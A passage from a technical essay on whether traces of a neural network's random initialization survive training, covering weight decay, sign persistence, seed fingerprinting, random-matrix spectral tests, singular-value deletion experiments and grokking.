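How much of the starting point survives depends only on the decay setting, λ, and the sum of the step sizes. Language models usually train with λ = 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). Their step size typically rises to a peak during a short warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave, so its average after the warm-up is midway between the peak and the final value.

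*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) lists the training settings for a model with a billion weights. The step size rose to 0.0005 over 2,500 steps and then fell for 22,500 steps. If it fell to zero, the step sizes add up to 0.0005 · (1,250 + 11,250) = 6.25. With λ = 0.1, c is then exp(−0.625), or about 0.54, so just over half of every initial value remains at the end of training.

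The table applies the same calculation to other runs, so the values in the last column are calculated rather than measured. The fifth row assumes that the step size followed the same curve, stretched over a longer run. The last row uses the settings of a smaller model that Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained for many more steps in *Transformers Are Born Biased*.

| Training run | Peak step size | Weight decay | Steps | Calculated share of W0 left (c) |
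|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues, 100 billion tokens | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.54 |
| The same with smaller steps | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.88 |
| The same with larger steps | 0.001 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.29 |
| The same with weaker decay | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 25,000 | 0.94 |
| The same settings for 1 trillion tokens | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 238,000 | 0.003 |
| Li and colleagues, small LLaMA-style model | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 0.001 |

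With ordinary settings, c can therefore range from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Bordt and colleagues plotted the corresponding curves for other models. In a model with 124 million weights, some of the initialization remained at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, even the corrections from the first 40% of training had decayed to roughly zero, and the initial values, which are older, had decayed at least as far. For Llama 3 405B, Bordt and colleagues assumed a decay of 0.1 and found that the corrections from the first 10% of training were gone.

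Longer training should continue this trend. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of recent updates, with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses this memory as a fraction τ of the run. At a constant step size, c is exp(−1/τ), so a memory of one fifth of the run leaves 0.7% of W0. *Power Lines* hypothesizes that the best τ gets smaller as models train on more text per weight, and most new models train on far more text per weight than older ones did.

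Weight decay also complicates subtracting W0. The total change in the weights is ΔW = U − (1 − c)·W0, where U is the accumulated corrections. If c is 0.54, subtracting all of W0 from the trained weights leaves U − 0.46·W0. Subtracting c·W0 instead leaves only U. If c is close to zero, the trained weights are already essentially U. Using OLMo-7B's seed to reconstruct and subtract its initialization would therefore remove very little noise, so leftover initialization can hardly be what makes its weights hard to understand.

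But W0 can still affect the final weights through the path that training took, even after its own values have faded. Bordt and colleagues make this point about early training data, which can influence the final weights in the same way after the corrections from that data have decayed. The coefficient c measures only the residual initialization, not how much U depends on W0.

### Signs that outlast training

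In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a transformer and counted how many weights had a different sign from the one they started with. If the trained weights were unrelated to the initial ones, half the signs would differ. The share that differed rose early in training but typically remained well below half in every part of the network.

If the initial and final weights follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of weights that change sign is arccos(ρ)/π. A quarter of the signs would change at a correlation of 0.71, and 40% at 0.31.

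Sakai and Ichikawa explain the persistence by the fact that a weight can change sign only by passing through zero. When steps are small, it first has to drift into a narrow band around zero, and most weights never do. Let h be the probability that a weight enters the band at all, and g an upper limit on the probability that it returns after moving well away. The probability of at least k sign changes between clearly positive and clearly negative values is then at most

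h·gᵏ⁻¹,

plus a small term for unusually large steps. If h were 0.2 and g were 0.1, at most 20% of weights would change sign once or more, and at most 2% twice or more. In models from about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, the estimates of both h and g fell as size increased. The argument breaks down if something pulls the weights toward zero strongly enough, a case the paper treats as unusual.

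A weight can keep its initial sign even when little of its initial value is left. Weight decay shrinks a weight without changing its sign, and later corrections may push in the same direction as the starting value, as they did in the two-weight network. Large weights also tended to keep growing in the stamped-letter experiment, which is consistent with corrections reinforcing the starting value. The update itself can therefore carry information about W0 through its signs.

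The signs of the trained weights look random to an analyst who doesn't have the initial weights. Sakai and Ichikawa compared the singular values of sign matrices from three trained models, including the language model TinyLlama-1.1B, with those of truly random sign matrices, and the two distributions nearly coincided. The signs were also hard to compress, with an estimated information content close to one bit per weight. Yet someone with the seed could predict most of the signs in a model like the one Sakai and Ichikawa tracked. The matrices passed only a few of the possible tests, so these results don't show that the signs are pseudorandom.

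The absolute values of the weights compressed much better. Part of that difference would appear even without training, because the absolute values of zero-mean Gaussian noise have a positive average, and a matrix with that average in every entry accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of their sum of squares. The rest might reflect learned structure, but measuring how much of the extra compressibility comes from training would require a comparison with the absolute values of random noise.

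Sakai and Ichikawa also tested whether the signs need to be random. They replaced the random signs with a simple pattern generated from two short lists of numbers per row and column, kept the initial weights away from zero, and added a penalty early in training for weights that approached zero. With suitable settings, sign changes became rare and the model's predictions got only slightly worse. The trained sign matrix remained much easier to compress than usual. So a network can learn with signs that are far from random, and the apparent randomness of ordinary sign matrices is mostly inherited from initialization and contributes little that a simple pattern could not. But the experiment set the pattern before training, so it doesn't show that the signs in a finished network could be replaced.

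### Fingerprints of the seed

To look for traces of the seed in a network's behavior, Li and colleagues gave untrained transformers 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the next token each network ranked as most likely. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if the predictions were uniformly random, even the most common one would appear only two or three times. In one network, the most common prediction appeared 58.5 times as often as this baseline. This happens because untrained layers pull the representations of different inputs toward a common direction, which the seed determines.

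The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model's design. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, one seed produced the same favorite token at every input length, in up to 6.35% of cases, and another seed produced a different favorite in up to 10.2%. In a small LLaMA-style model, the top token made up less than 0.1% of predictions and changed with input length. That is still above chance, but it identifies the seed much less clearly than the headline figure suggests.

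Training greatly weakens the link between a network and its initialization. Li and colleagues trained a model on one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared its final hidden layer with that of its untrained copy on random inputs. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model from a different seed, but they were consistently higher on average.

They used this difference to build an identification test, which also appears under the name SeedPrints in an ICLR 2026 paper (Tong and colleagues). The test runs two models on the same random inputs and finds the positions in the final hidden layer that have the highest average values in both. For each of these positions, it measures whether the inputs that produce high values in one model also do so in the other. It then compares these correlations with those from two matrices of pure noise to get a p-value,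 the probability of correlations at least this strong if the models were unrelated. Li and colleagues declare a match when the p-value is below 0.01.

The researchers trained four LLaMA-style and four Qwen-style models from scratch on about 10 billion tokens. Each trained model matched its own initialization with a p-value of at most 0.0028, and most p-values were far lower. None of the eight pairings of a trained model with the wrong initialization matched. The LLaMA-style models had all seen the same text in the same order, so shared data can't explain the matches.

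The test may still find matches somewhat too easily. For unrelated pairs, a well-calibrated test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one of the two versions of the test, all eight mismatched pairs had p-values below 0.43, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the pairs were independent. Pure noise is probably an imperfect stand-in for an unrelated network. Such a bias hardly affects matches with p-values of one in a billion, but it makes those near the threshold less certain.

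Li and colleagues also report a direct comparison of weights, made with a rival method. For two of the LLaMA-style models, the cosine similarity between all initial and all trained weights was 0.58, where 1 means that the two lists are proportional. The rival method requires at least 0.8 for a match, so they count this as a failure. The value still shows considerable overlap after 10 billion tokens. Some of that overlap doesn't depend on the seed, since two models trained from different seeds had a similarity of about 0.33 in another experiment. A likely reason is that certain scaling weights start at exactly 1 in every model.

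The fingerprint survived continued training. Li and colleagues took a model trained on web pages and trained it further on children's stories or computer code. In both cases they could match the result to its parent and reject a model from another seed that had trained on the same new text. They also matched CodeLlama-7B to its parent, LLaMA-2-7B, after 500 billion tokens of further training (p = 0.002). Because parent and descendant also share everything the parent learned, these results are weaker evidence about the initialization than the comparisons with untrained copies, which are the only ones that isolate the seed.

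Even those comparisons show only that a trace exists. The small LLaMA-style model in the last row of the decay table shows how small a detectable trace can be. Its layers hold about 85 million weights, and two unrelated lists of that length typically have a correlation of about 0.0001. If the trained weights are about as spread out as the initial ones and the corrections are unrelated to W0, the correlation between initial and trained weights would equal c, which is 0.0014. That is more than ten times the typical chance value, so a simple test could identify the seed with near certainty. Yet deleting the residual would change a typical weight by only about 0.1% of its initial size. Detecting a trace is therefore not evidence that the network uses it. Testing that requires an experiment that removes or replaces the residual.

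Suzuki and colleagues tested whether a model's seed can be identified from the text it generates. They trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. A classifier trained on many samples from each model identified the source of a new text 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The models became harder to tell apart when training was extended to a trillion tokens. According to the calculation above, c would have fallen from about 0.54 to 0.003 over the same extension. But the loss of the residual may not be why the models became harder to tell apart, since models trained on more of the same data also learn more similar functions.

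Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *TokenPrint* that shared data leaves a much stronger mark on a model's predictions. They compared the 20 most likely next tokens in different models for 250 factual prompts. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48. The average was 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their base models, and 0.22 between models with no known relationship. Each of the two related groups contained only three pairs. Two Pythia models became similar within the first 1% of training, when they could answer hardly any of the prompts correctly. A model's predictions thus depend mainly on its data, though its hidden layers may still carry a faint trace of its seed.

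### Testing two finished models for a shared start

Even without the seed or the initial weights, an investigator can test whether two models started from the same random initialization. One test relies on the fact that the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two networks start from separate random initializations, neuron 17 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in the other than to resemble any other neuron there. But if they share an initialization and neither moves too far from it during training, neurons with the same number should resemble each other most.

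The investigator measures how similar the neurons are when paired by number, then shuffles the neurons of one network and measures again. If the original pairing scores higher than each of 999 random shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Unlike Li and colleagues' test, this one doesn't depend on a model of the noise. It requires only that training treats all neurons in a layer alike and that their order is arbitrary in at least one of the two networks.

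*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) develops tests of this kind and applies them to two models with the OLMo-7B architecture that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens, the p-values were spread broadly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models, so similar training alone didn't produce a false match. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for independence without using the weights, by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. A match on that test reveals a shared training history and need not involve the initialization.

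A shared start matters in ownership disputes, and it can also allow one model to pass traits to another through training data. It matters for the comparison with obfuscation because an investigator needs so little to detect it. Each network's residual might look like pure noise on its own, as the sign matrices do. But if two networks carry the same residual and a simple statistic can find the match, the pair is not pseudorandom with respect to that statistic. The second network then works as a partial key to the first. The mask in arithmetic modulo 7 had the same weakness, because an attacker who had two values with the same mask could cancel it by division.

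## Spectral tests and removal experiments

An analyst who has only one trained network, with no seed or related model to reveal its initialization, has to rely on differences between random matrices and learned ones. The usual approach is to examine the singular values of the weight matrices, because those of a large random matrix follow a known distribution. The analyst can then delete the parts of the weights that fit this distribution and measure how much the network's performance drops.

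### The singular values of pure noise

Any n×n matrix is a sum of n simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + σₙuₙvₙᵀ.

Each piece takes the part of the input along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along another direction uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm.

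Suppose the entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, like those of W0. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that as n grows, the density of singular values at x approaches

(1/π)·√(4 − x²), for x between 0 and 2.

This distribution forms a quarter circle when plotted on suitable axes. About 61% of the singular values lie below 1, and the bulk ends at 2. At width 4,096, the largest singular value of a pure noise matrix is typically within 0.01 of 2.

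*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) also gives the law for matrices of other shapes. A suitably scaled random matrix four times as long as it is wide has singular values from 0.5 to 1.5. Because the lower edge of this bulk is above zero, training can push singular values out at either end.

### When an added pattern stands out

We can now add to W0 a pattern of strength s, the matrix s·uvᵀ, where u and v are directions unrelated to W0. The sum maps v to s·u + W0·v. The second term is a random vector of length about 1, nearly at right angles to u, so the result has length about √(s² + 1). For s = 2 this is 2.24, more than W0 alone produces in any direction. For s = 0.5 it is 1.12, which does not stand out because W0 alone stretches some directions by almost 2.

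The exact threshold follows from the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. In the limit of large square matrices, an outlier appears only if s is greater than 1, and its position is s + 1/s. The outlier's singular vectors then point partly along the true directions, with a squared overlap of 1 − 1/s². Squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

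| Strength s | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |

At s = 2, the recovered direction is 30 degrees from the true one. At s = 1.1, it is about 65 degrees off, and the outlier is barely above the bulk. In a layer of width 512, the largest singular value of pure noise varies by about 0.01 between draws, so this outlier would be hard to recognize. At s = 0.5, the top singular vector gives no information about the pattern. Someone who knows W0 can subtract it and recover the pattern exactly at any strength.

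The formulas already work well for small matrices. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) added patterns of strength 3 and 2 to random 100×200 matrices. The average squared overlaps were 0.940 and 0.859, close to the predicted 0.939 and 0.860.

Weight decay lowers the threshold. If the residual initialization is c·W0, its bulk ends at 2c and the threshold is c. With c = 0.54, the value calculated earlier for a model with a billion weights, a pattern of strength 1.1 would produce an outlier at 1.37, well above the bulk's edge at 1.08. The squared overlap would rise from 0.17 to 0.76. This assumes that the accumulated corrections add no noise.

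Spreading the pattern over many directions raises the threshold. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) studies patterns with many equally strong directions. For a square matrix and a small share r of its directions, its formula gives a critical s² of about 1 + 2.4·r^(1/3). If a pattern has 41 directions at width 4,096, r is about 0.01 and each direction needs a strength s of about 1.23 to separate from the bulk. Weaker patterns still change the shape of the bulk, so an analyst may detect a pattern without being able to isolate it. The flat updates that Muon may produce would be an extreme case.

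### Updates that depend on the noise

The theorem assumes that the pattern is independent of the noise, but gradient descent computes the update from W0. Suppose, for example, that u and v are the directions that W0 already stretches most. Adding 0.5·uvᵀ then raises the top singular value from 2 to 2.5, the same value an independent pattern of strength 2 would produce. Subtracting 0.5·uvᵀ instead lowers that singular value to 1.5 and leaves no outlier.

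In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) extended the theory to updates that depend on W0. In very wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps, the bulk still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and a limited number of outliers can leave it, but the condition for leaving now involves the correlations between the update and W0. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, the bulk stayed in place through thousands of steps while a few outliers separated from it. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly.

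The scaling of updates suggests that a feature-learning update can cross the threshold in a wide layer, while a lazy one stays far below it. This is an inference, not a theorem about trained networks. A lazy update depends on W0, but that can't change the result much, because adding a matrix never moves any singular value by more than that matrix's spectral norm, which for a lazy update is only about 0.016 at width 4,096. The spectrum alone therefore can't reveal a lazy update, but someone with the seed can regenerate W0 and subtract it to recover the update exactly.

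Lauditi and colleagues' results for deep linear networks are consistent with this. Outliers emerged at nearly the same time at every width under μP, but their growth depended strongly on width under NTK scaling.

The split between a random bulk and a few learned outliers describes language models less well. Lauditi and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-style models on 4 billion tokens under μP, at widths from 192 to 1,536, and found that training reshaped the whole bulk instead of producing a few outliers. They attribute this to the number of outputs. A classifier with ten classes receives error signals along at most ten output directions, but a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has far more outputs than neurons in a layer. Their simplified model reproduces the effect after a single training step, but there is still no theory of the full training run. Without one, an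 analyst of a language model can't simply label the bulk as the initial weights W0 and the outliers as the update.

### Randomness tests on trained networks

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 and examined their weight matrices. After training, most singular values of the matrix between the first two hidden layers still formed a bulk close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve, and a few larger ones lay outside it.

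Their next test used the gaps between neighboring singular values. In a random matrix, neighbors repel each other. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the density of gaps of size g is close to

(πg/2)·exp(−πg²/4).

Under this formula, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% if the singular values were independent points. The gaps in the trained matrix did not deviate significantly from the formula (p = 0.40). Neither did those in the fully connected layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, three much larger image classifiers.

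Thamm and colleagues then tested the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of each vector follow a bell curve with a known width. Most vectors of the trained matrix passed this test, and the ones that failed belonged to the largest singular values.

They compared training regimes by multiplying the network's output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues did. The table gives the results for the same layer.

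| Training | Test accuracy | Singular values | Vectors that look non-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (α = 5) | 50.4% | almost unchanged from the start | none |
| Typical (α = 1) | 55.2% | some outliers | those with the largest singular values |
| Rich (α = 0.5) | 52.7% | more outliers | those with the largest and smallest |

"Rich" is another name for feature learning. All three networks passed the gap test, so only the outliers and the singular vectors distinguish the regimes.

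The lazy network reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Part of what it had learned was in the layer that looked untouched. When Thamm and colleagues restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, although their tests had not detected the update in the trained matrix. They then subtracted W0 from the trained weights and repeated the tests on the difference, where the vectors with the largest singular values did look non-random. The threshold predicts this contrast, which is the clearest case in which knowing the seed would help an analyst.

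These networks were trained without weight decay, so subtracting W0 from the trained weights left only the accumulated gradient steps. The singular values of this difference still passed the gap test. Passing the test therefore establishes little about the source of a random-looking bulk in a trained matrix, which may come from the update as well as from W0.

### Deleting small singular values

If the bulk is only noise, a network should work without it. The same group tested this in a second paper, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022). They set singular values to zero one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy as they went. Their main networks were a fully connected one with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons and a small convolutional one called miniAlexNet, both trained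 on CIFAR-10. They also trained versions with label noise, shuffling a given share of the labels so that the network had to memorize wrong answers.

In a convolutional layer of miniAlexNet trained on correct labels, about 90% of the singular values could be deleted before training accuracy fell sharply. When all the labels were random, only about 30% could be deleted. The network had evidently stored the memorized labels in singular values of intermediate size. But the corresponding singular vectors look random when their entries are tested, so in this case the random-looking part of the matrix contained a good deal of learned information.

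In the fully connected network with 40% label noise, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues got larger gains by also correcting the singular values they kept. Noise raises an outlier from s to s + 1/s, so they reversed that shift. In the square example, this turns 2.5 back into 2. Together, the two steps raised accuracy by an average of about 1% at 20% label noise and several percent at higher levels, with a largest gain of 6%.

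They found no gain from filtering networks trained for 500 epochs instead of 100, and suspect that the longer training mixes the memorized labels with the useful structure. For VGG19, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, filtering gave a small improvement on the images used to tune the filter and none on new ones. The gains depended on wrong labels, most likely because filtering removed what the network had memorized, so they are weak evidence that the leftover initialization itself does harm.

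Deleting small singular values is also an imprecise way to remove W0. In a square random matrix, the largest 10% of the singular values account for about 31% of the sum of squared entries. Deleting the other 90% therefore leaves almost a third of the noise, along with whatever the update contributed to the remaining directions.

The number of outliers varies widely between networks. Nishikawa and colleagues counted singular values above the random edge in three image classifiers. One layer with 512 singular values had 20 outliers after training on handwritten digits and 95 after training on CIFAR-10. In AlexNet, a layer with 4,096 singular values had 10 or 11. These counts assume that each matrix is the sum of noise and a low-rank signal. They chose networks for which an earlier study had rejected a rival description of the spectrum. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur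 Distribution* (2026) uses the same split to decide how much to delete from vision transformers, but calls it a modeling device and doesn't assert that trained networks really have this structure.

### Small singular values in transformers

The group that proposed the filter later reached a different conclusion about language models. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) analyzed BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Pythia with 410 million weights. They ranked the singular values of each weight matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. For BERT and Pythia, they then deleted one group at a time and measured the damage.

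In Pythia, they applied each deletion to all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity severely for every matrix type. But in the two matrices of each feedforward block, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting groups in the middle.

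A direction's effect on a layer's output depends on the input as well as on the singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes 5 to the output if the layer's inputs typically have a component of 50 along it, while a direction with a singular value of 2 and a typical component of 1 contributes only 2. Staats and colleagues found that the important small singular values often lay below the lower edge of the bulk, and that their vectors lined up with directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In Pythia this alignment was absent at initialization and appeared late in training, so these small singular values are learned structure rather than residual initialization.

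The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of each attention layer, stayed closest to the random law in all three models. In Pythia, deleting singular values from them usually did less damage. The comparison uses a Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted to each matrix's own variance, so a matrix can match it even if weight decay has replaced most of its initial values. A close match therefore shows that a matrix looks random, but not that it still contains W0.

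Fine-tuning made the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and found that deleting the smallest tenth of its singular values hardly changed accuracy if done before fine-tuning, but reduced it sharply if done afterwards. They suggest that compressing an aligned model by removing its small singular values could erase its alignment, but the experiment tested question answering, not safety training.

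Later work supports the view that directions with small singular values can be important. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the matrix that turns a model's final hidden layer into scores for each token. In one comparison, removing directions with small singular values changed the predictions 4.3 times as much as random removals of equal length. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, assumes the findings of Staats and colleagues without testing them independently.

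*SLORR* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, measures the damage from simply removing the small singular values of a Llama-type model with 135 million weights. It also tests models trained with a penalty that favors low-rank matrices. The table gives the perplexity on educational web text.

| Share of parameters kept | Ordinary training | Weak penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
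| 100% | 20.03 | 20.29 | 20.79 |
| 90% | 30.31 | 22.56 | 21.73 |
| 70% | 120.20 | 30.94 | 24.55 |
| 50% | 6,204.80 | 620.10 | 101.18 |

Compression methods usually store each matrix as two thin factors, so keeping 90% of a square matrix's parameters keeps only 45% of its singular values. Even so, the ordinary model relied heavily on the part that was cut. With 70% of the parameters kept, its loss per token rose by 1.79, from 3.00 to 4.79.

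The models trained with the penalty did almost as well at full size and lost much less when cut. At 70%, the model with the stronger penalty had a perplexity of 24.55, compared with 120.20 for the ordinary model. A language model can therefore learn the task almost as well while depending less on its small singular values. Sakai and Ichikawa similarly found that a simple pattern could replace random signs if it was set before training. In both cases, the trained network relied on components that it could have done without if it had been trained differently.

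### Removing the random part from lazy networks

None of these deletions in language models isolates the initialization. Two experiments in an appendix by Staats and colleagues come closer because they use networks in which whole matrices are known to be random or nearly random.

The first experiment compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one in the lazy regime. Each had three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values in the layers hardly affected the normal network, but the lazy network's accuracy fell significantly.

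The second experiment compared a fully trained network with one whose first two weight matrices stayed frozen at their random values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. Deleting enough singular values from each network's first two matrices to remove 80% of their total lowered the fully trained network's accuracy to 50% and reduced the partly frozen one to random guessing.

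The frozen matrices contained nothing learned, so a spectral test would classify them as pure noise. But the later layers had learned to use the particular mixtures of pixels that these matrices produced. The deletion destroyed many of those mixtures, because removing 80% of the total from a square random matrix leaves only about a tenth of its directions. The network needed the random matrices in the same way that the two-weight network needed its starting weights. This doesn't mean the matrices were hiding anything, since anyone could see that they were random and read off what they computed.

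### Networks built from untrained random weights

Some networks learn only by selecting which of their random weights to keep. This research began with the "lottery ticket" experiments of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They trained a network, deleted the weights that had ended up smallest, reset the remaining ones to their initial values and trained again. After several rounds, networks with more than 95% of their weights deleted performed almost as well as the full ones. Later researchers found that deleting the right weights could make a network perform far better than chance without training the remaining weights.

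*Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks* (Ivan and Florian, 2020) turned this selection into an ordinary training problem. Each weight w stays fixed and gets a number t, which gradient descent adjusts. If t is positive, the network uses w, and otherwise it uses zero. Switching between w and zero has no useful gradient, so the method treats the switch as a smooth ramp when computing updates to t. In a second version, a negative t flips the sign of w instead of setting w to zero.

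The table gives average accuracies over five runs. The "few" rows include an extra penalty for every weight that the method deletes or flips.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.96% | 79.68% | 90.45% |
| Delete freely | 98.05% | 78.22% | 87.47% |
| Flip freely | 98.14% | 79.93% | 87.85% |
| Delete few | 96.83% | 72.38% | 76.13% |
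| Flip few | 97.22% | 72.34% | 74.34% |

With the penalty, training deleted fewer than 8% of the digit network's weights and left the rest at their random starting values. The network reached 96.8% accuracy, against 97.9% with ordinary training. ResNet-18, a deeper network, lost much more accuracy, 14 percentage points, when training could delete only a few weights.

These networks need their random starting weights to work. Training contributes only a list of deletions or sign flips, which is useless without the starting weights it belongs to. In the case of sign flips, applying the same list to a fresh draw of random signs produces signs that are again independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The resulting network is statistically identical to an untrained one, so everything learned is gone.

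The network computes with its final signs, so anyone who has them can run and study it without the seed. An analyst who knew the seed could also tell which signs training flipped, but that wouldn't explain why the resulting combination recognizes digits. The starting signs resemble a mask in that they and the final signs are each hard to interpret alone, while comparing the two gives the flips. Unlike a mask, however, the starting signs don't cancel when the network runs.

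Deleting weights can also produce a working network when the starting weights aren't random. Ivan and Florian gave all the weights in each layer the same size and varied the share of positive ones. When every weight was positive, the starting weights had no randomness, yet deleting about 65% of them left a network that reached 95% accuracy on the digits. Convolutional networks were more sensitive to imbalances between positive and negative weights.

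*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that very wide transformers with random weights are universal approximators when given suitable prompts. All the information about the target function is in the prompt. The proof shows only what is possible, and ordinary models do learn through their weights, but it is another example of random matrices taking part in a useful computation.

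### What randomness tests can miss

A randomness test checks only a few properties of a matrix. The distribution of singular values, for example, summarizes the 262,144 entries of a 512×512 matrix in 512 numbers. Any rotation of the singular vectors leaves these numbers unchanged, but it can completely change what the layer computes.

The test on singular vectors measures how often entries of each size occur, so reordering the entries doesn't change the p-value. Yet the order of 512 different entries can encode nearly 3,900 bits. A more elaborate test could search for patterns in the order, but its designer would have to know which kind of pattern to expect, and there may be patterns that no efficient method can find.

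Thamm and colleagues give a simple example in which every such test must fail. A student network learns to imitate perfectly a teacher network that has the same design and random weights. If the student ends up with the teacher's weights, its matrices follow all the laws of random matrices, even though training determined every entry. Knowing the teacher's seed would help an analyst find a simple pattern, but subtracting the student's own W0 would not, because the difference between two unrelated random matrices is another random matrix.

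## The same task learned in the two regimes

A network can learn the same task differently in the two regimes, and what an analyst gains from separating W0 and ΔW depends on what the network has learned. The best-studied example is modular addition. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It can memorize the training examples or find a rule that also covers new pairs.

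Networks often do both in turn. They soon get every training example right but fail on new pairs for thousands of steps, then improve quickly. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it "grokking".

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the learned rule from the weights. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100%.

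The rule places the numbers evenly around a circle and adds them by rotation. For p = 7, the number 5 is 5/7 of a turn and 4 is 4/7 of a turn. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 2/7, and 2 is the right answer. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. It then combines the two angles using the identity

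cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency separates neighboring answers poorly. With k = 1 and p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2.

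Nanda and colleagues found this structure with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. The matrix that encodes the input numbers had significant components at only six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them. The matrix that turns neuron activity into scores lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of its Frobenius norm outside them. Most neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a single frequency.

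The researchers also removed parts of the computation. When they kept only the ten directions in the neuron activity, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. The remaining, unexplained activity acted as mildly harmful noise in this network, unlike in the language models in the deletion experiments.

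### What weight decay cleans up

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. They identified three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, up to epoch 9,400.** The network comes to depend on the five frequencies, although its loss on both training and new pairs stays flat.
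- **Cleanup, up to epoch 14,000.** Weight decay removes the memorizing component, and the loss on new pairs drops suddenly.

The cleanup can't be the removal of leftover initialization. With a step size of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the decay formula leaves about a quarter of each initial value after 1,400 epochs and less than a ten-thousandth after 9,400, when the cleanup starts. The network had therefore learned the component that obscured the rule at that point.

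### From a memorized table to a rule

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network memorizes in the lazy regime. In their account, it first fits the training data with the features it had at random initialization, and learns better features only later.

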